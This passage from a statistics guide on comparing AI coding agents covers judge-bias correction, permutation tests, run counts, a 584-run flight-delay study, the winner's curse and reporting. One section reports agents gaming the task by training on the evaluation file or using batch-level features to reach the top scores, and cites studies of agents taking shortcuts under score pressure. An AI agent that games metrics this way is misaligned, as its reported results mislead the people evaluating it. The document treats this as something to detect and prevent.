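$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (h_i - f_i)$$

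If the judge's average score over 200 artifacts is 78, and it scores 6 points higher than people do on the sample they also scored, the corrected mean is 72. The interval around that mean also allows for uncertainty in the 6-point difference. The version of this correction in evalstats gives the judge's scores less weight if they predict the human scores poorly.

Many researchers instead check that the judge agrees well with people and then analyse its raw scores. Arawjo shows this isn't safe. In simulations with biased judges and graded scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". A judge can distinguish good work from bad and still favour one group by a small, constant amount, which a large sample then makes statistically significant.

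One demonstration used 860 student essays on four topics. Six automated judges agreed "substantially" with people on average, and their scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Neither the human scores for all the essays (p = 0.47) nor the corrected analysis (p = 0.31) showed a significant difference.

The correction makes human grades go further. If $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores, $n$ human grades are worth

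$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

With 30 human grades, 300 artifacts and $\rho^2 = 0.4$, the effective sample size is 47. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a $\rho^2$ below 0.2 not worth using. The evaluator also has to tune the judge's prompt on other artifacts, since tuning it on the sample would hide the judge's errors.

The correction is of little use for two models with five runs each. The package requires at least 50 artifacts and 15 human grades per configuration, and it can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs. Ten artifacts are few enough for people to grade them all.

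### An exact test for five scores against five

The t-test assumes that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and five runs per model are too few to check this. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. If both models' scores follow the same distribution, every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five is equally likely, and there are $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways.

Take model A's five means from the table above (64, 66, 69, 83 and 88), and suppose model B's tools score 50, 54, 58, 61 and 67. A averages 74 and B 58. A's scores add up to 370, so the question is how many groups of five reach at least that total:

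| Group | Total |
|---|---|
| 66, 67, 69, 83, 88 | 373 |
| 64, 67, 69, 83, 88 | 371 |
| 64, 66, 69, 83, 88 (observed) | 370 |

Every other group has a lower total. Three more divisions give B an equally large lead, so the two-sided p-value is 6/252 = 0.024. The t-test gives 0.022.

In a two-sided permutation test with five runs per model, there are 252 ways to divide the runs into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per model there are only 20 ways, so the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10, as in Fisher's test, and no difference in quality, however large, can reach the 5 percent level.

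If the runs took place in rounds and conditions changed between rounds, the evaluator should swap scores only within a round. Five rounds then allow only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.063, so this version of the test needs at least six rounds to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

### When only some runs deliver a program

Suppose A has the same five scores, but model B delivers a working tool in only two of five runs, with scores of 80 and 90. A's working tools average 74 and B's average 85, so B seems to build better software.

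This comparison includes all of A's runs but only the B runs that went well enough to finish. A's two best tools average 85.5, so B's lead could come entirely from this selection. The bias is small when nearly every run finishes. For example, Tao and colleagues compared their quantum programs' solutions with those of a standard algorithm only where the programs ran, but 96.7 percent of them did. The bias matters more when one model finishes far more often than the other, as A does here.

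There are three reasonable ways to report such results. The p-values come from Fisher's test for completion and from permutation tests for the rest:

| Method | A | B | p | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: completion | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 | How often does the model deliver? |
| Separate: quality of finished tools | 74 | 85 | 0.33 | How good are the tools it delivers? |
| Failures scored as zero | 74 | 34 | 0.14 | What is an average attempt worth? |
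| All outcomes ranked, failures last | Better in 68% of pairs | Better in 32% of pairs | 0.41 | Which model is likelier to do better in one attempt? |

Separate figures keep the most information, so they are the best default as long as the evaluator doesn't present the quality figures as a fair comparison of the models.

Scoring failed runs as zero gives each model a single average, but that average depends on the score chosen for a failure. B would match A's average only if each failed run scored 67 points, more than two of A's finished tools scored, so A's lead doesn't depend on the exact choice. If the two averages were closer, the choice might matter.

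Ranking the runs doesn't require putting a value on failure, only assuming that any finished tool is better than none. Comparing each of A's five runs with each of B's five gives 25 pairs. A's run ranks higher in all 15 pairs where B's run failed and in two of the other ten. However, ranking ignores the size of differences, so losing by one point counts as much as losing by 80.

The bookkeeper may also be able to recognise a failed run and start again. At its observed success rate, B takes an average of 2.5 runs to produce a finished tool, which would score about 85. But running A three times and keeping the best tool gives an average of 84.6, if the bookkeeper can tell which is best.

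## A worked case: 52 runs of each configuration on one task

Evaluators rarely run one configuration often enough to see how its scores are distributed. Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka ran each of nine configurations 52 times on the same task for their September 2026 study *Identical Runs, Different Results*. With that many runs, they could check how often comparing only a few would have misled them.

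### The task and its score

The agent has to improve working code that trains a program to predict flight delays. The code uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The agent has 40 experiments and limited computing time. It can test its ideas on an evaluation file of flights with known outcomes but may not train on that file. After the run, the researchers use the delivered code to retrain the program and score it on a holdout, a set of flights the agent never sees.

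The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen delayed flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Suppose two delayed flights have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two punctual ones have 0.6 and 0.1. The program orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The starting code scored 0.7148, and the runs that kept to the rules improved on it by an average of 0.028, or about three more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred.

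Grading adds almost nothing to the variation in these scores. Grading on a limited set of flights introduced noise of 0.00049, about a twentieth of the typical run-to-run standard deviation.

The 584 runs belong to three studies:

| Study | What the researchers ran | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six harnesses on six model endpoints, three times each, plus eight runs on a seventh endpoint before a usage quota ran out | 116 |
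| 2 | Three harnesses (pi, Hermes and OpenCode) with two small models, 52 times each | 312 |
| 3 | The same three harnesses with a larger model, 52 times each | 156 |

An endpoint is a model as one hosting service offers it. All the models have downloadable weights.

Study 1, which averaged three runs of each harness, resembles the comparisons most teams make. On four of its six complete endpoints, the gap between the best and worst averages was only 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between the best and worst runs of a single harness. Six equally good harnesses would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance. The ratio was higher on the other two endpoints (1.9 and 3.0), but only because one harness had used little of its computing time.

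Three runs were enough to show a large difference in cost. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, pi cost between \$0.05 and \$0.11 per run and Claude Code between \$1.21 and \$2.95. Most of the gap came from differences in prompt caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. The cache covered at least 97 percent of pi's input and at most 11 percent of Claude Code's. With another DeepSeek model on the same service, caching worked normally for Claude Code.

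### More variation within configurations than between them

Study 2 produced these scores, leaving out the runs that broke the task's rules:

| Configuration | Compliant runs | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
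| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The best and worst of the six configurations differ by 0.0095 in mean score, which is less than the median standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107).

Some of the differences between configurations are real. With about 50 runs, each mean has a standard error of roughly 0.0107/√50 = 0.0015. The means of six equally good configurations would span about 0.004 by chance, less than half the observed spread.

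Among runs of the same configuration, those that used more of their computing time allowance tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.55). This doesn't show that forcing an agent to use more time would help, because an agent may continue for longer when its search is already going well. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the allowance still completed their 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computing time.

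To test small comparisons, the researchers took every possible draw of three compliant runs from one configuration and compared its average with every such draw from another configuration on the same model. The configuration with the lower overall mean came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the pair. A calculation that treats the scores as normally distributed gives the same two figures, so we can use it to estimate the error rate for other numbers of runs:

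| Runs of each | Weaker one ahead, widest gap on one model (0.0053) | Weaker one ahead, narrowest gap (0.0015) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 46% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% |
| 20 | 7% | 34% |
| 52 | 1% | 26% |

Going from three runs to five barely helps with the narrowest gap, but someone who picks the wrong configuration there loses only 0.0015.

### How many runs these gaps need

The researchers estimated the necessary number of runs with a rule of thumb:

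$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s$ is the run-to-run standard deviation, $d$ is the true difference, and $n$ is the number of runs of each configuration. This is the earlier formula for sweeps, with the same 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent power, which give the factor 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7.

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, proposed a rule that uses the round number 16 so that statisticians could estimate sample sizes from memory. For the larger model's gain of 0.0091 and a standard deviation of 0.0104, the rule gives 16 × (0.0104/0.0091)² ≈ 21 runs.

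| Comparison | Gap | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six configurations | 0.0095 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two harnesses on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two harnesses on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Two harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The rule slightly overstates power for small samples. Lehr calculated that when it calls for ten observations per group, the true power is 76 percent. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation with the t-distribution when there are fewer than about 30 observations per group. For the larger model, the exact calculation raises the number of runs needed from 21 to 22.

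Uncertainty about the gap matters far more. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* describes a comparison that needs 64 people per group according to the rule. Varying the assumed difference and standard deviation modestly around their expected values changed the answer to anywhere from about 30 to 160. In the flight study, the interval for the larger model's gain is 0.0066 to 0.0115, which corresponds to 14 to 40 runs. The interval for the gap of 0.0039 reaches almost to zero, so those two harnesses may hardly differ. The harness gaps in the table are probably too large, because they are the widest on each model and were chosen after the runs.

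Solving the rule for $d$ gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect:

$$d = \frac{4s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 52 runs of each configuration and a standard deviation of 0.0107, the smallest detectable difference between two means (80% power, two-sided 5% significance level) is about 0.006. With five runs of each, it is about 0.019, twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six means.

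### What a larger model added

Study 3 replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 in the same three harnesses. The average score, over about 150 runs per model, rose by 0.0091. This is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. But the gain is only 0.87 of a run-to-run standard deviation, so in a comparison of single runs, the smaller model would have scored higher 28 percent of the time.

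The last column estimates what would happen with five runs of each model, again assuming normally distributed scores:

| Harness | Gain | 95% interval | Smaller model ahead, one run each | Smaller model ahead, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 0.0110 to 0.0193 | 15% | 1% |
| Hermes | 0.0067 | 0.0021 to 0.0113 | 33% | 16% |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 0.0016 to 0.0094 | 35% | 19% |
| All three | 0.0091 | 0.0066 to 0.0115 | 28% | 12% |

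The larger model helped pi more than twice as much as it helped OpenCode or Hermes. This is an interaction between model and harness, estimated by subtracting one harness's gain from the larger model from another's. The gain for pi exceeded OpenCode's by 0.0097, or 3.3 standard errors (p = 0.003 after Holm's correction for three pairs), and Hermes's by 0.0085 (p = 0.015).

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because its estimate contains the noise of four means instead of two. The 16 in the rule becomes 32, so detecting an interaction of 0.0097 takes about 37 runs of each of the four configurations, compared with about 19 of each for a simple difference of that size.

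Study 2 shows a similar pattern. OpenCode had the highest mean of the three harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash and the lowest on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, while pi went from lowest to highest. This is weaker support than an independent study would give, because both studies use the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs. If pi's mean in those runs was low by chance, its gain looks too large in both studies.

GLM-5.3, the larger model, delivered a usable result in 144 of 156 runs (92.3 percent), and Flash did so in 150 (96.2 percent). Eight of GLM-5.3's 12 failed runs broke a rule, and the other four delivered code that failed when the researchers tried to score it. All six of Flash's failed runs broke a rule. Fisher's test gives p = 0.22, so the data don't show that GLM-5.3 is less reliable. Confirming a difference between these two rates would take roughly 600 runs of each model.

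### The highest scores broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs in Study 2 broke the task's rules. Five added the evaluation file to their training data and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to make predictions for, so each flight's prediction depended on which others were in the file. These runs scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs, and the best compliant run scored 0.7695.

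None of the ten had read the hidden flights. Those that trained on the evaluation file may have produced better predictors, because they had extra data from the same year as the holdout. Their scores still can't be compared with those of agents that didn't use the file.

Only 3 percent of runs broke a rule, but counting them changes the ranking. Four of the five runs that trained on evaluation data came from Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. That configuration moves from fifth place to third when every run is counted, and Hermes with DeepSeek narrowly overtakes pi with DeepSeek for first. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six means grows only from 0.0095 to 0.0098.

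The problem is worse for someone who wants to keep only the best program. If we draw runs at random from all 312, the chance of including at least one of the top seven is 7 percent with three runs, 20 percent with ten and 68 percent with fifty. The highest score among many runs is therefore quite likely to come from a run that broke the rules, so evaluators need to check compliance before they rank the runs.

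The researchers searched the delivered code for both violations and read every match. They had considered flagging any run whose best evaluation score was more than 0.03 above its holdout score, but this would have excluded two compliant runs and missed two that trained on evaluation data. It is safer to make violations impossible or easy to test for. An evaluator can keep the labels behind an interface that returns only a score, and can check whether the prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch change.

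The rate of rule-breaking can be much higher than 3 percent. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) had agents improve published machine-learning results and found violations in up to 47.9 percent of runs with a standard harness, but none with a harness built around search. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that agents under repeated pressure to raise a visible score often took shortcuts, and that an explicit instruction against shortcuts mostly prevented this.

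### Keeping the best of several attempts

A few runs can't rank the configurations reliably, but choosing the best of them can give a team a better program. The researchers calculated what happens if a team makes $k$ attempts, rejects any that break the rules or fail to run, and keeps the one with the highest score on the evaluation file.

They did not need to simulate this. Suppose a configuration has $n$ recorded runs, of which $m$ are unusable, and the usable ones have ranks from 1 (worst) upwards. The team keeps the run with rank $r$ if all $k$ draws come from the unusable runs and the $r$ lowest usable ones, and at least one draw is the run with rank $r$ itself. With replacement, the chance of this is

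$$\left(\frac{m+r}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{m+r-1}{n}\right)^k$$

Applying the formula to every run gives the distribution of the final score on the holdout:

| Attempts | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raise the median by 0.0081, with an interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098. The low end improves more than the high end, so extra attempts mainly protect against a bad run.

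Variation between runs makes configurations harder to rank, but it also means that a second or third attempt can be better than the first. Repeated attempts help only if the team can tell which one is best. In this case the team could, because a configuration's runs ranked almost identically on the evaluation file and the holdout (a rank correlation of 0.99).

Several attempts with a smaller model can also score about as well as one attempt with a larger model, for less money. The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median score of 0.7473, and a single attempt with GLM-5.3 had a median of 0.7482. At list prices without cache discounts, the three Flash attempts cost about \$1.90 and the single GLM-5.3 attempt about \$9.50. However, checking three programs for violations takes more work than checking one. A team that can afford three attempts with GLM-5.3 can expect a score of about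 0.7564.

### Two-thirds of the improvement disappeared a year later

The evaluation file and the holdout both contain flights from 2006. To find out whether the improvements would last, the researchers retrained all 464 programs that could be scored in Studies 2 and 3 and tested them on a million flights from 2007:

| Result | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting code | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
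| Compliant runs that scored below the starting code | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Span of the six means in Study 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Median run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| pi's gain minus OpenCode's | 0.0097 | 0.0023 |

The starting code scored slightly higher on the 2007 flights, so they were not harder in general. The agents had apparently tuned their programs to features of 2006, although the researchers did not test why the gains shrank. Hiding the holdout did not prevent this, because it came from the same year as the file the agents could see.

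In 2007, the larger model's gain was still 3.8 standard errors from zero, but detecting it would take about 82 runs per model instead of 21. The interaction between model and harness was only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it may not hold outside 2006. Within a configuration, a program's 2006 score only weakly predicted its 2007 score, with a rank correlation of 0.38. A team that picks its best program on last year's data should test it on newer data before using it.

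### How far the results carry over

All 584 runs attempted the same task, and other tasks may have much more or less variation. The means and standard deviations in Study 2 imply that differences between the six configurations account for only about 9 percent of the variance in compliant scores, compared with 46 percent for the much more varied configurations that Wiedmann and colleagues tested. Variation also depends on the kind of improvement. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results when the gains came from routine engineering, such as using a stronger base model, and varied more when the gains depended on a new insight.

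The researchers used hosted models, which a provider can change at any time. They ran the two GLM models on consecutive days, so a change in the service could have contributed to the larger model's gain. Such a change is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because scores did not drift during the GLM-5.3 runs and the gain was similar (0.0075) in Study 1, where runs of the two models overlapped in time. Study 1 had only eight runs of one model and nine of the other, however.

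The researchers planned the comparison of variation within and between configurations, and the test of the larger model. They noticed the interaction only after seeing the data. After scoring the runs, they defined the policy of keeping the best attempt and added the 2007 test. To find out whether pi generally benefits more from a stronger model, they suggest repeating the experiment with another model family and a plan fixed in advance.

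## Choosing a model, confirming the choice and reporting it

The bookkeeper eventually has to choose a model, even if the evidence is still uncertain. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) separate interpreting the data from deciding what to do, because a decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### How much evidence each decision needs

Dropping a hopeless model takes little evidence, and a public claim takes a lot. The last two rows assume true success rates of 80 and 60 percent:

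| Decision | Sufficient evidence | Runs per model | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a model that plainly fails | At most one success in five runs | 5 | Under 1% for a model that succeeds 80% of the time |
| Pick one of two good models | More successes than the other | 5–40 | 25% with 5 runs, 2% with 40 |
| Claim publicly that one is better | A significant test on new runs | 82–91 | At most 5% for a false claim, 20% for missing the difference |

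The number of runs worth buying before a choice depends on the cost of choosing badly. Suppose a run costs \$5 and a failed run costs the firm another \$30 in wasted time. If the firm will use the chosen model for 100 runs, picking the 60 percent model means 20 extra failures, or \$600. With 1,000 runs, the loss is \$6,000. Adding the price of the comparison to the expected loss from a wrong choice gives:

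| Runs per model | Chance of picking the worse model | Expected cost, 100 future runs | Expected cost, 1,000 future runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | \$200 | \$1,550 |
| 10 | 16% | \$200 | \$1,090 |
| 20 | 8% | \$250 | \$690 |
| 40 | 2% | \$410 | \$540 |

The small user should stop after five or ten runs of each model, and the large user after about 40. Neither needs the 82 runs that a significance test would require. If the true gap is smaller than 20 points, a wrong choice is more likely but does less harm.

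### A screen followed by a confirmation

When there are many candidates, it is wasteful to run them all 80 times. A cheaper plan begins with a screen of five runs each and drops every model with at most one success. The binomial formula gives the chance that this rule, or a stricter one, drops a model:

| True success rate | Dropped if at most 1 of 5 succeed | Dropped if at most 2 of 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|
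| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 30% | 53% | 84% |
| 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 70% | 3% | 16% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 6% |

The first rule almost never drops a good model. Even with six models that all succeed 80 percent of the time, it has only a 4 percent chance of dropping any of them. It also keeps nearly half of the models that succeed 30 percent of the time, which is acceptable because the second step can still reject them. The stricter rule removes more weak models and suits an evaluator who has many candidates and can accept losing a good one.

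The evaluator then runs the surviving models again, choosing the number of new runs based on the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose the firm's current model succeeds 60 percent of the time and only a gain of at least 20 percentage points would justify switching. With one survivor, the sample-size formula gives 82 runs each for the survivor and the current model. With four survivors, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0125 and the number rises to 116 runs for each of the five models, or 580 in total.

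If one model has a true success rate of 80 percent, it passes the screen 99.3 percent of the time and the confirmation 80 percent of the time, so it passes both about 79 percent of the time. The chance of any false claim stays at or below 5 percent, whatever happened in the screen, because the confirmation test uses only new runs. The firm could save money by confirming only the model that did best in the screen, but with five runs per model, that is often not the best model.

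New runs of the same task are enough for a single workflow, but a broader claim also needs new tasks.

### Why the winner of a screen looks better than it is

Suppose six models all succeed 70 percent of the time and each gets five runs. The highest of the six counts averages 4.66 successes, or 93 percent. If the evaluator picks the model with that count and runs it five more times, it will average 3.5 successes, or 70 percent. The average falls by 23 points because the evaluator picked the model partly for its luck, which doesn't carry over to new runs. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

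Including the old runs in the confirmation would leave some of that luck in the result. If the winner gets 20 new runs and the evaluator pools all 25, the winner's score still averages almost 75 percent instead of 70. An ordinary test on the pooled runs also assumes that the evaluator chose the model before seeing any of them, so its false-alarm rate no longer holds.

If the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $\mu$ be the candidates' average success rate, $s$ the standard deviation of their true rates and $e$ the standard error of one measured rate. With roughly normal distributions and independent errors, the best estimate of a model's true rate is

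$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{measured rate}-\mu)$$

If the candidates average 70 percent with a spread of 10 points, and each model gets five runs ($e$ = 20.5 points), the fraction is 0.19 and a model that scored 5/5 has an estimated success rate of 76 percent. This estimate already accounts for the selection, but it depends on a good guess of how much the candidates differ.

The same formula gives a threshold for changing a setup that already works. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals improved on the version they would replace. If $\mu$ now stands for the average true effect of a proposed change, the expected gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

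$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the average change lowers the success rate by 2 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 6 points. A change is worth keeping only if its measured gain exceeds 4.5 points. If the expected true gain must exceed one point to justify switching, the threshold for the measured gain rises to 7.75 points.

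In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final instruction scored higher on the items used to select it than on 600 other items. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Choosing a rewrite of the instructions on half of the items and confirming it on the other half did no better over whole runs than keeping whichever version scored higher. Confirmation is therefore most valuable to someone who has to report the size of a gain or pay for a switch.

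*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that reusing the selection data is safe in one case, when the evaluator tests whether an update of the winner beats the winner. A lucky score makes the winner harder to beat, so the selection can only make false upgrades rarer. The proof covers pass-or-fail results on independent test items, and the evaluator must choose the update procedure without using those results. It doesn't cover a claim that the winner beats the other candidates.

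Keeping the best of several programs raised scores in the flight-delay study. This also differs from choosing a model, because the team uses the selected program itself and doesn't need the model to repeat its success.

### Three leads tested on new tasks

Nguyen went through the whole sequence three times while trying to improve the Gemma 4 coding agent. In each screen, the unchanged agent and several variants ran twice on the same 48 tasks, for 96 runs each. Nguyen then compared the variant with the most successes with the unchanged agent again, on tasks outside the screen.

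Nguyen had set the criteria for success beforehand. The gain had to be at least 3.45 points, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025 when repositories were the units of analysis. At least three repositories had to improve, and the gain had to stay positive with any one repository left out. The candidate also could not take more than 1.2 times as long or cause more infrastructure errors.

| Change to the agent | Variants screened | Lead in the screen | Gain on new tasks | Successes on new tasks (changed, unchanged) | p |
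|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or thinking limit | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 62 and 63 of 288 | 0.60 |
| File editing | 2 | +1.0 | −0.39 | 101 and 103 of 512 | 0.60 |
| Added sub-agent step | 2 | +5.2 | +4.10 | 118 and 97 of 512 | 0.04 |

None of the three passed. Chance alone could have produced their leads in the screens. A single agent's score in a screen had a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the highest of five independent normal values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. The best of five variants that have no effect would lead the unchanged agent by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. Nguyen estimates that leads at least as large as the observed ones would occur in 9, 59 and 10 percent of such screens.

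All five variants in the first screen beat the unchanged agent, but their leads were all measured against the same unluckily low score. The unchanged agent had 19 successes in that screen, then 21 and 20 in the next two. Its low first score raised all five leads, so they are not strong evidence that the changes helped.

The third change, the modified agent whose gain might not carry over to other repositories, remains unresolved. It failed only the p-value condition. Nguyen had estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. A change with no effect would almost always fail the rule, so a failure only halves the odds that the change has a gain of that size rather than none. The observed gain of 4.10 points is evidence in the change's favour.

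There are also good reasons not to call it an improvement. Most of the gain came from three repositories with 27 of the 128 tasks, which could be due to chance or to a change that helps only certain projects. The candidate was also the third Nguyen had tested, and correcting for three tests would lower the p-value threshold to 0.0083. Nguyen had also built it after seeing the second candidate's results on the same 128 tasks.

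Settling the question requires tasks that no experiment has used. Only 100 of Nguyen's 579 validated tasks are unused, and 68 of those come from a single repository. Larger screens would not help much, because ranking the variants reliably would take about 830 runs of each, more than the 512 in a confirmation. Nguyen recommends small screens, mainly to catch broken variants.

The rule has to stay fixed. In simulations, a change with no effect passed at most 0.5 percent of the time on the full set of 200 confirmation tasks, but 41 percent of the time if the evaluator could drop the worst tasks after seeing the results.

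### When to stop adding runs

Adding a few runs and testing again when a result just misses significance makes a false finding more likely, because each new test can produce one and the evaluator stops only when the result is significant. With unlimited runs and repeated testing, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level will eventually become significant even if the models are equal.

Patra and Jha simulated studies comparing two identical groups and checked the p-value up to 100 times in each. The p-value fell below 0.05 at least once in 37.6 percent of the studies.

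Stopping early is harmless when further runs can't change the decision. In the five-run screen, a model passes once it has two successes and is eliminated once it has four failures, so the evaluator can stop at either point. A model with an 80 percent success rate then needs only 2.5 runs on average. The evaluator shouldn't report two successes in two runs as a 100 percent success rate, though, because the runs stopped before any later failure could lower it.

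The simplest method for a confirmation is to plan one or two early looks at the results, with stricter thresholds. Patra and Jha give the example of testing at about 0.005 halfway through and about 0.048 at the end, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

Other tests let the evaluator check the results after every run. They work like a series of fair bets against the claim that the models are equally good. Suppose models A and B each make one run per round, and the evaluator ignores rounds in which both succeed or both fail. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any remaining round. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets half of the current money on A in each of these rounds, so a win for A multiplies the money by 1.5 and a win for B halves it. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time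 and declare A better once the money reaches \$20, with at most a 5 percent risk of doing so when the models are equally good.

Hu and Tang describe PACE, a published test that uses this bet. It requires at least eight wins for A, so five rounds are never enough. If A succeeds 80 percent of the time and B 60 percent, the test takes about 70 rounds on average. The guarantee covers one candidate chosen in advance and tested on new data, so it doesn't remove the winner's curse.

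In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) tested a related method on poker agents, whose results depend heavily on the cards. They simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries with no true advantage and up to 5,000 hands each. Checking an ordinary 95 percent interval after every hand from the 30th onwards, and stopping as soon as it excluded zero, led to a false claim of advantage in 1,227 entries (61 percent), half of them within 59 hands.

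Their method replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95 percent probability that all of them contain the true value. When the researchers recalculated the 1,227 false claims this way at the same stopping points, all but one disappeared. This version is only approximately valid. It raised false alarms in 10.4 percent of entries, instead of 5 percent, when it ran for all 5,000 hands. An exact version exists, but it needs a limit on the possible results that the evaluator can justify without looking at the data.

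The guarantee rests on assumptions that development runs can violate:

| Poker evaluation | Development runs |
|---|---|
| The same agent and opponent throughout | The same model, harness, settings and tasks |
| Independent hands | A fresh environment for every run |
| A constant average result | No silent model updates and no drift with server load |
| A limit on results, declared beforehand | Automatic for pass or fail, and for scores on a fixed scale |

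Drift is the most likely problem. The betting test remains valid if both models run in the same round and drift affects them equally, but not if only one provider's service slows down.

These savings are unlikely to carry over to development runs. In poker, Li and colleagues cut the number of hands needed by a factor of about 74 with the approximate version, because they could use known probabilities to correct each result for lucky cards and for the agent's own random choices. Nobody has a comparable correction for a development run. The exact version typically cut the number of hands by a factor of only about 1.4, even in poker.

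Early stopping also saves the least testing when the choice is hardest. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, comparing models that perform similarly may take almost the full benchmark. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can differ between repeats of the same evaluation. An evaluator can test a stopping rule before relying on it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) did this by completing all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials in each of nine settings, recording where its rule would have stopped, and comparing the score at that point with the score after all the trials.

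### What to report

Published studies often leave out basic facts about their runs. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, examined 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers:

| Information in the paper | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Version of every model | 238 (73%) |
| Cost of a session | 165 (51%) |
| Variation between repeated sessions | 93 (29%) |
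| Full record of every session | 31 (10%) |
| Exact version of every harness | 15 (5%) |
| Dates of the runs | 5 (2%) |

Some of the missing details may be in linked code, which they did not check. Harness versions matter because harnesses change often. Baltes and Treude cite a study that found five harnesses each had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Across 35 releases of one of them, Qwen Code, token use per task rose from about 391,000 to 668,000 with the same model, and the success rate did not improve.

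Researchers also release records of individual runs less often than code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found released code for 83 percent of 24 AI research systems, but random seeds or execution traces for only 38 percent.

A small comparison can cover the essentials in about a page. For the bookkeeper's tool, it might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Every run | 11 started, 10 counted |
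| Exclusions, with reasons | One run of B lost its network connection and was replaced; counted as a failure, it would make B 3 of 6 |
| Counts before percentages | A: 5 of 5; B: 3 of 5 |
| Intervals | A: 57–100%; B: 23–88% (Wilson) |
| Configuration | Exact model and harness versions, prompt, reasoning setting, time and memory limits |
| Dates | December 1–3, 2026, in five interleaved rounds |
| Rules fixed beforehand | All required checks must pass; stop after five counted runs each |
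| Comparisons made | One, on overall success |
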